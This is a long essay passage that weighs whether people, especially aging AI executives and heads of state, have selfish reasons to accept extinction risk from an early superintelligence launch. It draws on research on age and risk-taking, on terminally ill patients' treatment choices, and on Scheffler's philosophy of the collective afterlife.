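The best evidence that people grow more cautious with age comes from their descriptions of themselves. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) used Dutch surveys from 1993 to 2011 and German ones from 2004 to 2011. The Dutch respondents rated six statements about investing, and the Germans rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In both countries, willingness fell by about 0.023 standard deviations with each year of age, so the decline over ten years was roughly half the gap between men and women. The decline slowed after about age 65.

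The effect of age is hard to separate from that of generation. To do so, Dohmen and colleagues had to assume that economic growth accounts for the changes in risk attitudes from one survey year to the next. When they instead followed the same individuals over time, they found a similar decline in willingness to take risks in Germany and a smaller one in the Netherlands.

People might become more cautious with age because they have less time to recover from a loss. If so, the effect of age should shrink once researchers control for how far ahead people plan. Dohmen and colleagues did this with another German survey and found almost the same age pattern. However, they also found that people give the future less weight only at older ages, and about seven in ten people in their main German sample were under 60.

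The decline also depends on what people are risking. Murray, Neyse and Schröder's *Changes in risk attitudes vary across domains throughout the life course* found that Germans become less willing to take risks with money, work and leisure as they age, but their willingness to risk their health hardly changes. Their general willingness to take risks also hardly changed, and rose slightly after 60, although the data came from the same German panel that Dohmen and colleagues had used. The Max Planck Society's *Risk-taking propensity changes, especially in young adulthood and in older age* describes a larger analysis of that panel, covering 44,076 people, which also found that the changes can differ between areas of life. A gamble on superintelligence is closer to a risk to health than to an investment in shares, so the apparent caution of older investors may not carry over to it.

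Behavior in experiments varies even less with age. *Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 57 articles in which participants chose between safe and risky sums of money. Among nearly 40,000 people, the correlation between age and risk-taking was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Older participants were slightly more generous, but the researchers judged that effect too small to matter in practice. Choices between small sums in a laboratory are a poor guide to how someone would gamble with their life, but the first prediction would be more convincing if older people took fewer risks in experiments, as well as saying that they take fewer.

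### Older chief executives

The evidence of caution is more consistent among company executives. In *CEO age and the riskiness of corporate policies*, Serfling (2014) studied American firms from 1992 to 2010 and found that those with older chief executives had steadier share prices. Older executives spent less on research and development and bought more companies in other lines of business, which spreads a firm's risks.

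The effect is small, though. Peltomäki, Sihvonen and colleagues (2021), in *Age, gender, and risk-taking*, examined 1,709 large and medium-sized American firms outside finance from 2006 to 2018. The average chief executive was 56. Firms whose chief executive was seven years older had share prices that were 2 to 3.5 percent less volatile, a difference that would lower the average firm's annual volatility from 39 percent to about 38. The effect was similar for finance chiefs. They found no clear effect of executives' age on how strongly a firm's shares moved with the whole market.

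Peltomäki and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, so the result doesn't simply reflect older executives running firms in steadier industries, such as railways rather than software. But a board that wants a few years of stability may deliberately hire an older chief executive. The firm's plans would then explain both the executive's age and the steadier share price.

The fall in research spending is the finding most relevant to AI. Research often pays off after an older executive has retired, which weakens the executive's incentive to fund it. *How Does CEO Age Affect Firm Risk?* attributes the lower risk of firms with older executives to this cut, and argues that the cut is deeper than is good for the firm. The pattern was absent in firms with more effective corporate governance, which suggests that a strong board can overrule an aging executive's caution. An AI company run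 by such an executive would probably develop superintelligence more slowly. The incentive would reverse only if the executive expected the research to keep him or her alive.

Reminders of death also seem to make executives less aggressive. Rice Business' *You Can’t Take It With You* describes research by Wei Shi, Robert Hoskisson and Yan Anthea Zhang on 296 deaths of independent directors between 2002 and 2012 (independent directors are board members from outside a company's management). After a director died, the company's chief executive made fewer acquisitions, especially large ones, and the effect was stronger when the death was sudden.

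Shi and colleagues considered two theories of how people respond to a reminder of death. In the first, they pursue status and wealth harder, because these bolster their self-esteem and seem to outlast them. In the second, they care less about such things and more about their relationships and inner lives. The results fit the second theory. Disruption at the company after the death could also explain the fall in acquisitions, but executives who lost a fellow director on another company's board also made fewer acquisitions at their own firm, where nobody had died.

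Chen, Crossland and Huang, in *That Could Have Been Me*, found that firms also did more for society after the death of a director. Chief executives who have just thought about dying therefore seem to become calmer and more generous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerful people will risk anything to escape death. But buying a rival company could not have extended these executives' lives, so the findings don't show what they would risk for a longer life.

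### Leaders who start wars

Studies of political leaders contradict each other. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The effect of age was greatest in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. But in personalist regimes, where power rests with one individual, older rulers were relatively less likely to fight.

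This reversal counts against the second prediction. A personalist ruler is freer than other leaders to act on private wishes, so if having little time left made people reckless, the effect should be strongest among such rulers. But an old dictator who starts a war risks losing power and perhaps his life, and winning would not make him live longer.

The danger of war may also affect who becomes leader, since voters who expect a war may prefer an older candidate. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, tried to avoid this problem by studying very close elections between candidates of very different ages, where luck largely decides who wins. Countries where the older candidate had narrowly won were much less likely to engage in military conflict afterward, the opposite of what Horowitz and colleagues had found for most regimes.

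The effect was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential systems where the leader's party also controlled the legislature. That makes sense if the effect comes from the leader, since these leaders have more freedom to act. Bertoli and colleagues have the better method for identifying a cause, but older candidates may also differ from younger ones in experience or party, and a close election doesn't remove those differences. We also can't learn from elections how age affects rulers who never have to win one.

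*War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) examines leaders who are running out of time in office, using data from 48 democracies with term limits from 1976 to 2000. Reaching a final term made a leader over 50 percent more likely to start a conflict. The obvious explanation is that voters can no longer punish a leader who isn't allowed to run again.

But having little time left in office doesn't always have this effect. *The Politics of Diversion* links short horizons to more aggression only when leaders risk losing power unconstitutionally, for example in a coup, and a president serving out a final term usually doesn't face that risk. Zeigler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. Time left in office is also a poor proxy for time left to live, since a 50-year-old president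 in a final term can expect to live with the consequences of a war for another 30 years.

Serious illness would be a better test, but leaders in the best-known cases behaved differently. In 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, who suffered repeated fevers from a damaged bile duct, joined the invasion of Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The last shah of Iran, who knew for years that he had cancer and kept it secret, hesitated as a revolution grew. Illness and strong medicines can change how a leader weighs the future, but they can also affect his judgment. Supporters may also desert a ruler they expect to die, because he won't be around to reward them. So even with a large sample of dying leaders, it would be hard to tell whether having less time to live makes people take more risks.

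None of these studies of leaders and executives looked at a gamble that could lengthen the person's own life. Wars and company takeovers can bring power, money or fame, which are worth less to someone who will soon die, while a longer life is worth more. An old leader could therefore avoid every war and still want superintelligence as soon as possible. Given these studies, we shouldn't assume that age makes leaders reckless in general, but we can't rule out that it would make them reckless about superintelligence.

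### What the heads of AI companies say about death

The people who run the best-known American AI companies are not old. At the end of 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI is 41, Dario Amodei of Anthropic is 43, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is 50 and Elon Musk of xAI is 55.

Altman has done the most to show that he wants a longer life. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that he provided all of the initial $180 million for Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to the average human lifespan. According to Fight Aging!'s *Background on the Funding of Retro Biosciences* (2023), he said he had emptied his bank account to pay for two goals, longer life and limitless energy. He had put about twice as much into Helion, the energy company, as into Retro. Fortune (2025) reported that he would also provide some of a further $1 billion for Retro to fund trials of three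 drugs, including a possible Alzheimer's treatment.

In 2018, Altman also joined the waiting list of Nectome, a brain preservation company, and told a reporter he assumed his brain would be "uploaded to the cloud." So he has shown interest in both living longer and possibly coming back after death.

These investments don't show that Altman wants to rush superintelligence. Retro could extend his life without endangering anyone else's, and the better its chances of success, the less he needs to take risks with AI to live longer. Rich people who don't run AI companies also invest in longevity. Marcus, in *Longevity Treatments for a 91-Year-Old?*, includes Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, among the technology billionaires putting fortunes into treatments for aging. Altman's interests in longevity and AI do overlap in one project, a model OpenAI built that redesigns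 the proteins Retro uses to rejuvenate cells. OpenAI said that Altman was not directly involved in that work.

Amodei has given a personal reason for wanting medicine to advance quickly. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors learned to cure in most patients a few years later. In a 2025 interview, Amodei said this was why he got angry when people called him a "doomer", since he understood what was at stake in faster progress. Both this remark and his suggestion that AI might let people live to about 150 were about other people's lives, and neither shows that he builds AI to live longer himself.

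Hassabis has long described his aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and he also runs Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. But he told *The Guardian* in 2025 that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer while researchers worked on problems such as cancer. Someone desperate to benefit from superintelligence in his own lifetime might be expected to wish that AI had advanced faster.

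Musk is the clearest counterexample. He told an interviewer in 2022 that we shouldn't try to make people live for a very long time, because most people never change their minds and society would get stuck with old ideas. Yet he publicly accepts more danger than any of the others. At xAI's Grok 4 launch in 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Someone could want to witness a great event like this without wanting to live to 100.

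Sergey Brin, the co-founder of Google, is an especially useful case because he is known to carry a gene variant that makes Parkinson's disease more likely. He has given more than $1 billion to research on the disease. He has also returned to Google to work on AI, and in 2025 he urged its staff to work harder because "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot." He said he came back because no computer scientist should be retired at such an exciting time. From his public statements, he appears to fund medical research because of his health and to work on AI because he enjoys it.

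Ray Kurzweil, a 78-year-old inventor who works at Google, best fits the second prediction. He has said for decades that he hopes to stay healthy until technology can keep him alive indefinitely, and he expects AI to make that possible. But he doesn't decide when Google launches its products.

### Rivalry, money and belief in the technology

Other motives are much better documented. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The email became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so Altman didn't write it for the public. Musk has since given a similar reason for starting xAI, saying that AI would happen with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch.

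Rivalry also explains why people who say they are afraid of AI keep building it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow the race alone, and that they want governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing at all costs "absurd". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives."

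The evidence on whether money motivates AI leaders is mixed. In a private 2017 journal entry that came out in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. People who give up money may still want power or a place in history. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commerce does. He is particularly appalled by the final paragraph of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he sees a man who thinks of himself as a superhero leading humanity. This is a critic's interpretation, and Amodei has not described his motives this way.

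All of these men believe that the technology will be enormously powerful, and several have believed it for a long time. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This shows that they knew of the danger, but not that they accepted it in order to live longer.

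Their ages make that explanation even less likely. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by 5 percent a year, Musk would wait about ten years and Altman about 18 if they acted purely in their own interest. Lower risks shorten the wait but don't always remove it. If Amodei treats his estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly as his chance of being killed, he should want to wait about 12 years. A middle-aged executive who cared only about living for centuries would have good reason to support a long, enforceable delay, as long as his competitors had to wait too. If he races anyway, the most likely reasons are that he expects others to launch first, thinks the risk is much lower, or doubts that waiting would reduce it.

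Some of what these executives say also conflicts with a simple wish to live longer. In August 2026 Altman said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future," according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears...* (2026). In November he and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

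That promise would be strange for someone who wanted above all to live for centuries. Never building superintelligence might mean dying at about 80, so a simple life-expectancy calculation would favor giving up control unless doing so was almost certain to kill him. But the promise requires no sacrifice until somebody has to keep it, and executives have an interest in reassuring regulators and the public. It is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want people to believe than of what they would do if they were old and superintelligence was ready.

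### Heads of government in their seventies

Some political leaders have a much stronger self-interested reason for haste. On September 3, 2025, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both then 72, talked about long life as they walked to a military parade in Beijing, and a live television broadcast picked up part of the conversation. Xi said that people now describe a 70-year-old as still a child. Putin's interpreter told Xi that people might replace their organs repeatedly, grow younger and perhaps become immortal. Xi answered that, by some predictions, people might live to 150 this century. Putin confirmed later that day that they had discussed the subject.

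The exchange shows that two of the most powerful people in the world are interested in living much longer, but not that they would risk extinction for it. Neither mentioned AI in the part that viewers heard, and organ transplants don't require superintelligence. Nobody has produced evidence that the conversation influenced either country's AI policy.

If Xi, now 73, thought only of his own lifespan, he should want to launch immediately at any risk below about 44 percent, assuming again that each year of delay would cut the risk by 5 percent. Yet he has agreed with Donald Trump to share information about the dangers of AI. Trump, who is 80, would have even more to gain from an early launch, but he gave rivalry with China as his reason for refusing to slow down.

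## What terminally ill patients accept, and how far the comparison holds

Old leaders rarely have to stake the years they have left on a chance of many more. Seriously ill patients sometimes do, like the heart patient in Bostrom's comparison. Without bypass surgery, this patient would probably live for several more months, with a daily risk of death that is small but keeps rising. Each part of his situation has a counterpart in the launch of superintelligence:

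| Heart surgery | Superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Heart disease | Aging and other ordinary causes of death |
| The operation | The launch |
| Death on the operating table | Catastrophe |
| More years in better health | A much longer and perhaps better life |
| Waiting for a more skillful surgeon | Postponing the launch while safety improves |

Bostrom wants this comparison to replace Russian roulette. A 2023 article by Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy had argued that building superintelligence is even riskier than playing that game. He is right that only the roulette player can safely refuse, but the length of life gained matters more than this difference. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death. If surviving gave the 33-year-old woman 1,400 years, a round of roulette would raise her life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,170. For the heart patient, an operation with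 the same risk would be a mistake if it gave him only one more week, even though his disease is fatal.

### What patients say they would accept

In 1990, Slevin and colleagues published the best-known evidence that illness changes what people will accept. At a London teaching hospital, they described a harsh course of chemotherapy to 100 people with newly diagnosed tumors and asked how much benefit would make it worthwhile. They put the same questions to 100 similar people without cancer and to about 1,200 doctors and nurses. The median answers were:

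| Smallest benefit that would justify harsh chemotherapy | Patients | People without cancer | Doctors and nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure | 1% | 50% | 10–50% |
| Added life | 12 months | 24–60 months | 12–24 months |
| Chance of relief from symptoms | 10% | 75% | 50–75% |

Fifty-three percent of the patients chose a one percent chance of a cure, the lowest they could choose, compared with 19 percent of the people without cancer. Some might have accepted an even lower chance.

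The patients seemed willing to accept a 99 percent risk, slightly above Bostrom's 97 percent, but they were mostly risking their comfort, while the woman would be risking 40 years of life. A patient whose chemotherapy failed would have suffered severe side effects and then died of cancer, probably at about the time they would have died anyway.

The patients also seem to have valued a small chance of a cure far above its effect on their life expectancy. They would accept the treatment for a 1 percent chance of a cure, which adds 2.4 months on average if a cure adds 20 years, but they wanted 12 months to accept it for longer life alone. Someone who felt the same way about superintelligence would accept a worse gamble than the expected years of life justify.

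Patients are much less eager for chemotherapy when it offers no prospect of a cure. In *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998) asked 81 Americans who had already had chemotherapy to imagine having four months to live. The median patient wanted nine more months before accepting severe side effects, which is close to the London figure. Only 22 percent chose chemotherapy over comfort care when it would add three months. Three times as many would have taken it to relieve their symptoms, even if it added no time.

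Patients' answers varied widely. A few would have accepted severe side effects for one more week, while others refused them even for two more years. One patient who would have accepted them for a week explained that somebody might discover a cure in that time. A woman who refused them for two years said she had already lived a full life and wanted nothing to spoil the time she had left. Older patients tended to demand a larger benefit, so having less time left did not make them more willing to accept a harsh treatment.

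Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012), in *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, asked patients to choose between a treatment with a guaranteed survival time and a "hopeful gamble" with the same average survival. According to Healio's *Survey* (2012), 77 percent preferred the gamble. In the breast cancer version, 83 percent gave up a guaranteed 18 months for a 10 percent chance of living at least four years. In the melanoma version, about 70 percent gave up a guaranteed two years for a 20 percent chance of living at least four and a half.

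These patients seem far bolder than the Dutch cancer survivors, who would have taken less than four certain years over a coin flip between ten years and death. The main reason may be that these patients' gamble put much less time at risk. Suppose the lucky tenth in the breast cancer version lived five years on average. The other nine tenths would then live about 13 months, so losing would shorten their lives by only five months. USC Schaeffer Center's *Innovation in Cost Cutting Measures* (2026), which puts the sample at 150 patients, describes the choice as an even chance of three more years or none, which makes the patients sound more reckless than they were.

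### What patients do

People who join phase I trials, the first and smallest tests of a new treatment, take real risks. The main purpose of these trials is to find a safe dose. In an interview with Reynolds for *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials*, Naoko Takebe of the US National Cancer Institute explained that usually only patients who have run out of standard options can join.

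Takebe and colleagues analyzed 465 such trials from 2000 to 2019, with 13,847 patients. The treatments killed 0.7 percent of them, and 8 percent died during treatment from any cause, including their cancer. Tumors shrank substantially or disappeared in 12 percent of the patients whose response the researchers could assess, and disappeared completely in fewer than 3 percent. The overall response rate rose from about 10 percent in the early trials to 18 percent in the most recent ones, while the rate of deaths caused by treatment stayed the same.

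A risk of less than 1 percent is much smaller than the risks in Bostrom's tables. We can't tell from these trials how many patients would accept a 50 percent chance of immediate death, because ethics committees wouldn't normally let researchers run a trial with that risk.

Patients can also get experimental drugs outside trials. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long allowed this under a system called expanded access and approves almost every request. Critics worry that this gives dying people false hope, since most drugs that enter trials never reach the market. *The ‘false hope’ argument in discussions on expanded access to investigational drugs* responds that expanded access almost always involves drugs in late phase II trials or beyond, which doctors already know a good deal about.

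A 2018 federal right-to-try law lets some patients take unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission. They must have a life-threatening illness, have exhausted the approved treatments and be unable to join a trial, and the drug must have completed a phase I trial. The manufacturer can still refuse to supply it. Even before the law, the FDA hardly ever refused permission.

Montana went much further in 2023, when it dropped the requirement that the patient be seriously ill, and in 2025 it passed a law to license clinics that offer experimental treatments. Campaigners for longer life supported these changes, which let a healthy person take an unproven anti-aging drug. These laws probably come closer than any others to accepting the personal case for risk. But they apply only to people who choose the drug for themselves, and somebody else must have tested it first.

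### Why these choices are hard to interpret

Many patients accept experimental treatment because they overestimate its benefits. The Institute of Cancer Research's *Cancer patients’ optimism exceeds what phase I trials can deliver* (2016) describes a survey of 301 patients at a leading British center, taken after a doctor had explained the trials to them. Of these patients, 80 percent were willing to take part, 47 percent thought the treatment would shrink their tumors, and 14 percent expected a cure. Actual tumor response rates were between 4 and 20 percent. Talking to the doctor had not changed the patients' expectations.

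Some participants in phase I cancer trials misunderstood what the trial was for. Fox News' *Cancer trial participants may have misconceptions* describes a survey of 95 participants, of whom only 31 knew both that the trial was meant to benefit research and that its rules, not their own doctor, determined their treatment.

The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early Phase Trials* points out that patients who say they are confident of benefiting may be expressing hope instead of estimating their odds. That can't fully explain their optimism, because patients also overestimated how many people in general would benefit. According to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*, some ethicists think unrealistic optimism prevents a free choice, while others think it is harmless unless it leads people to act against their own values.

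Other people influence the decision too. In the British survey, 44 percent of patients gave their doctor's recommendation as a reason for joining a trial, 24 percent gave their family's wishes, and 38 percent mentioned that the research might help others, according to CancerNetwork's *Realities of Phase I Clinical Trials May Not Match Patient Expectations*. A trial can still help future patients if the participant dies, but a failed AI launch would leave nobody to help.

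Treatment near the end of life may not reflect the patient's wishes. Login George, who led the research described in Rutgers' *For Cancer Patients, Oncologists Often Have the Final Word*, concluded that treatment often depends on which oncologist the patient has. In another study of 1,099 seriously ill people, nearly half preferred comfort to longer life (EMJ's *Advanced Cancer Care Often Misaligned*). Among those with advanced cancer who wanted comfort, 37 percent thought their doctors were concentrating on keeping them alive instead (UCLA's *Many patients with advanced cancer feel their treatment is not aligned*). We therefore can't assume that people who had one more round of chemotherapy wanted to live longer whatever they had to endure.

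The word "surgery" may encourage people to take risks. *Cure me even if it kills me* reports an experiment in which participants imagined having cancer and decided whether to accept a treatment. When the treatment would lower their overall chance of survival, 38 percent still accepted it if it was a medication, and 65 percent if it was an operation. When it would raise their chance, 27 percent rejected the medication but only 10 percent rejected an operation with identical results. People apparently find it hard to do nothing about a fatal disease, especially when a surgeon offers to remove it. Bostrom describes the launch as an operation, which may make it more attractive regardless of the odds.

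### What healthy people may get wrong

The gap between a 1 percent and a 50 percent chance of a cure could mean that illness distorts people's judgment, or that healthy people don't know how precious life becomes when little of it is left. Slevin and colleagues questioned half of their patients again three months into treatment and found no significant change. The patients' willingness was therefore more than a panicked reaction to the diagnosis, and it persisted after they had experienced some chemotherapy.

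Bostrom sides with the patients. In the study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, surrogate decision-makers underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time alive for better health. Patients still alive a year later were even less willing. Seabury, Goldman and colleagues estimated from terminally ill patients' treatment choices that these patients valued their therapy at 23 times its cost on average (*Patients Value Metastatic Cancer Therapy More Highly Than Is Typically Shown*, 2012).

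This is a good reason not to dismiss a dying person's wish for more time as irrational, but it only weakly supports taking the gamble. If old people value their remaining months too much to trade even one for excellent health, they may be just as reluctant to risk all of them on a launch. The woman of 33 also knows well what ordinary healthy years are worth, because she is living them.

Gaskin, Kong and colleagues (1998), in *Treatment Choices by Seriously Ill Patients*, tried to explain why normally cautious people choose dangerous treatments when they are very ill. Their model depends on the share of a patient's expected good years that remains after a diagnosis. A man who expected 20 good years and learns that he has one has kept only 5 percent of them. If a loss of that kind makes people willing to gamble, most of us lack that reason to do so, because we still expect to live as long as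 we did before.

She might come to see 40 years as a terminal diagnosis if she compared them with 1,400. Bostrom encourages that comparison, and it isn't irrational. But the cancer patients had lost something they were counting on, so their behavior doesn't show how she would or should respond to a gain she had never expected.

Her preferences may well change when she is old or ill, but she can wait until then to accept desperate odds, if a launch is still possible and she doesn't die suddenly. Häggström suspects that if an average person today were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would find the question absurd and name no figure. His suspicion gets some support from the Londoners without cancer, who wanted good odds of a cure even when they were risking only side effects.

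### Decades left instead of months

The comparison is closest for somebody who is dying. Suppose the heart patient has six months left and surgery would give him ten years. Success multiplies his remaining life by 20, so on life expectancy alone he should accept a risk of death of up to 95 percent if the surgery must happen now or never. For the woman, success multiplies her remaining life by 35, and the threshold is 97 percent. The two thresholds are almost the same because this calculation depends only on the ratio, not on how much life each person already has left.

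If each additional year is worth less than the one before, the two thresholds may no longer be similar. Under the power function with an exponent of 0.74, the heart patient's threshold is 89 percent and the woman's is 93 percent. But under the bounded function with a scale of 40 years, his is still 94 percent while hers is only 37 percent, because each of his ten years still adds substantial value and most of her 1,400 add almost none.

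The two patients differ even more in how long they can wait for safer surgery. If the risk of surgery falls by 5 percent a year, the heart patient should go ahead at any risk below about 93 percent, according to the timing rule. At a risk of 50 percent, he should wait only if the risk were falling by more than 80 percent a year. For the woman, the threshold under the same rule is 32 percent. If her risk starts at 50 percent, she should wait about 23 years, assuming a realistic death rate.

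A better medical comparison for her is a small aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen that could one day burst and kill her. Surgeons usually leave a small one alone and scan it regularly, because trials found that patients who had early surgery lived no longer than those who waited. They operate once it grows large enough to be more dangerous than the surgery. This comparison keeps Bostrom's point that refusing treatment isn't safe, without implying that she has only months to decide. It weakens the selfish case for launching soon, but not the case for launching eventually.

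She also has other options, whereas 56 percent of patients in the British survey said they were considering a trial because they had no alternative treatment. She may benefit from decades of ordinary medical research, and she can arrange to have her brain preserved.

### Odds that nobody has measured

A surgeon can tell a bypass patient what share of earlier patients died, which is around 2 percent for a routine operation in the United States. No such record exists for superintelligence because nobody has launched one before, and expert estimates of the danger range from a few percent to near certainty.

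A gamble can be rational even when its odds are uncertain. If the woman thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent, she can treat it as 30 percent when deciding whether to launch now or never. But she has no way to correct a mistaken estimate, and the phase I patients suggest that a hopeful person would overestimate the chance of benefit. Suppose she thinks a safe launch has a 40 percent chance of giving her the long life, when the true figure is 10 percent. If she has no chance of a long life without superintelligence, correcting her error lowers her threshold from 93 to 77 percent. If she has a 10 percent chance without it, the threshold falls from 70 percent to zero.

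Independent approval would help her avoid such errors. Before a trial can begin, people who don't profit from the drug review the evidence and the wording of the consent form. No regulator has to approve a superintelligence before its developers launch it, and those developers may gain money or glory that she won't share. This affects the personal argument only because it makes the odds less trustworthy and perhaps worse. If she knew the risk was 5 percent, the lack of official approval would give her no further selfish reason to refuse.

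### One operation for everyone

Doctors normally learn from the patients who go first. In a phase I trial, a few volunteers take a low dose, and researchers raise it only if those volunteers stay reasonably well. The woman would benefit if other people could try superintelligence before her, but a launch exposes everyone at once. Developers can test the system beforehand, as in Bostrom's later models, but they can't use what they learn from a failed launch to make the next one safer.

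Apart from this loss of information, the number of people on the operating table doesn't change the woman's selfish calculation, unless extinction is worse for her than an ordinary death. But it matters greatly to whether her willingness could justify a launch, because the other patients haven't agreed to it.

Bostrom replied to a critic that the heart patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analyzing the tradeoffs can help him make it. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation. But unlike a heart patient, who can refuse treatment, someone who dislikes Bostrom's result can't avoid the risk if others launch superintelligence.

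Even people with the same disease want very different things. Only 17 percent of the lung cancer patients were willing to let a coin flip choose between chemotherapy and comfort care. Silvestri and colleagues concluded that doctors who follow rules based on average preferences will often fail to give patients the treatment they want. A doctor can treat each patient differently, but the developers of a superintelligence would have to choose one launch date for everyone.

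## Whether dying in human extinction is worse for you than dying alone

If a launch fails, the 33-year-old woman loses the 40 years she had left, just as she would if a car killed her this afternoon. On the simplest view, extinction is no worse for her than any other sudden death, however much worse it is for the world. Jones relies on this view when he lets a cure for disease offset a risk of extinction, and we have relied on it for every threshold so far.

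People clearly care about what happens after they die, since they make wills, plant trees and try to preserve languages for future generations. How much worse this makes extinction for them, if at all, depends on why death is bad.

### Why death is bad at all

In "Death" (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that death is bad for the person who dies because it deprives them of the good things that more life would have brought. This deprivation account fits the calculation of the woman's gamble, which measures her loss from a failed launch by the years she would otherwise have had, regardless of how many people die with her. She loses 40 years if developers would otherwise never have launched, and about 774 expected years if they would otherwise have waited nine years to reduce a 50 percent risk.

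The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies. While we exist, death has not come, and once it comes, we no longer exist to be harmed. His Roman follower Lucretius added that nobody regrets the ages before their birth, so nobody should regret the ages after their death. (Nagel replied that a person could live longer than they do but could hardly have been born much earlier.)

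If Epicurus was right, a quick and painless extinction would not harm the woman, but neither would dying at 73, so a launch could not save her from anything. Only the quality of her life while it lasts would matter. She should then accept almost any risk of a painless death if superintelligence would make her life better, but she has no reason to gamble if she is already content. Someone who wants to gamble for centuries of life therefore can't use Epicurus to argue that failure is harmless, because those centuries are worth risking something for only if missing good years is bad.

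### Scheffler's two scenarios

*The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012) makes the best-known case that we depend on other people outliving us. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives that others will lead after we die. He asks us to imagine learning that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. Few of us would be indifferent, even though we wouldn't be there to see it. Many of our activities would also seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher will happily work toward a cure that may come long after her death, but she would have much less reason to continue if there would soon be no patients.

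Part of the horror in this doomsday scenario is that people we love would die early. To exclude this, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone can live out a normal life, but nobody will come after them. James describes a world so listless that the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities and stop caring about them.

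Scheffler then points out that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and that no world leaders hold crisis meetings about it. We know that we and everyone we love will die, yet we still find plenty worth doing. He concludes that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He means only that our ability to find things worthwhile depends more on humanity's survival than on our own, not that we care more about humanity than about ourselves in every context. Some things would still matter in an infertile world, such as relief from severe pain and probably friendship.

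Scheffler also distinguishes the claim that our activities would matter less to us if we lost confidence in humanity's future from the further claim that they would really be worth less. In support of the second claim, he imagines a drug that would make us falsely believe humanity was going to survive. We wouldn't think the drug as good as actual survival, so we seem to believe that the value of what we do depends on the future itself. But he accepts that we could be wrong about this, and he is unsure whether scholarship, for example, would lose any of its value.

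This further claim is the one that matters for the gamble. In both scenarios, people live for years knowing that the end is coming, but a launch that killed everyone without warning would give nobody time to lose heart. So if Scheffler is right only about our feelings, dying in a sudden extinction is no worse for the woman than dying in a car crash.

### Replies to Scheffler

Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt and Niko Kolodny commented on the lectures in the 2013 book version. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article *Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf accepted that news of humanity's end would upset people badly at first, but thought they should eventually "snap out of it". They could still make beautiful things and help each other. Frankfurt thought that painting a marvelous picture could satisfy an artist even if nobody would be left to admire it. He also suggested that we may want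 the species to continue simply because natural selection gave us that desire. This objection is weaker because, as Scheffler says of parental love, an evolutionary explanation of a feeling doesn't make it any less real.

Travis Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* considers how people ought to react. It describes an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, and the guests may not photograph it or discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so she would be mistaken to think it worth less. Timmerman argues that most people spend most of their time on projects like hers, which benefit people already alive, and that cancer researchers and others could switch to such projects. The absence of future generations might then be regrettable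 without making most people's lives worse overall. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning could survive both of Scheffler's scenarios.

Mark Johnston disputes the comparison between our own survival and humanity's. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he points out that a condition for valuing anything needn't matter more to us than the things we value. Without the Big Bang nothing would matter to us, but nobody cares more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection and answered that humanity's survival, unlike a condition such as oxygen, also matters to us for its own sake. That is true, but it doesn't follow that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

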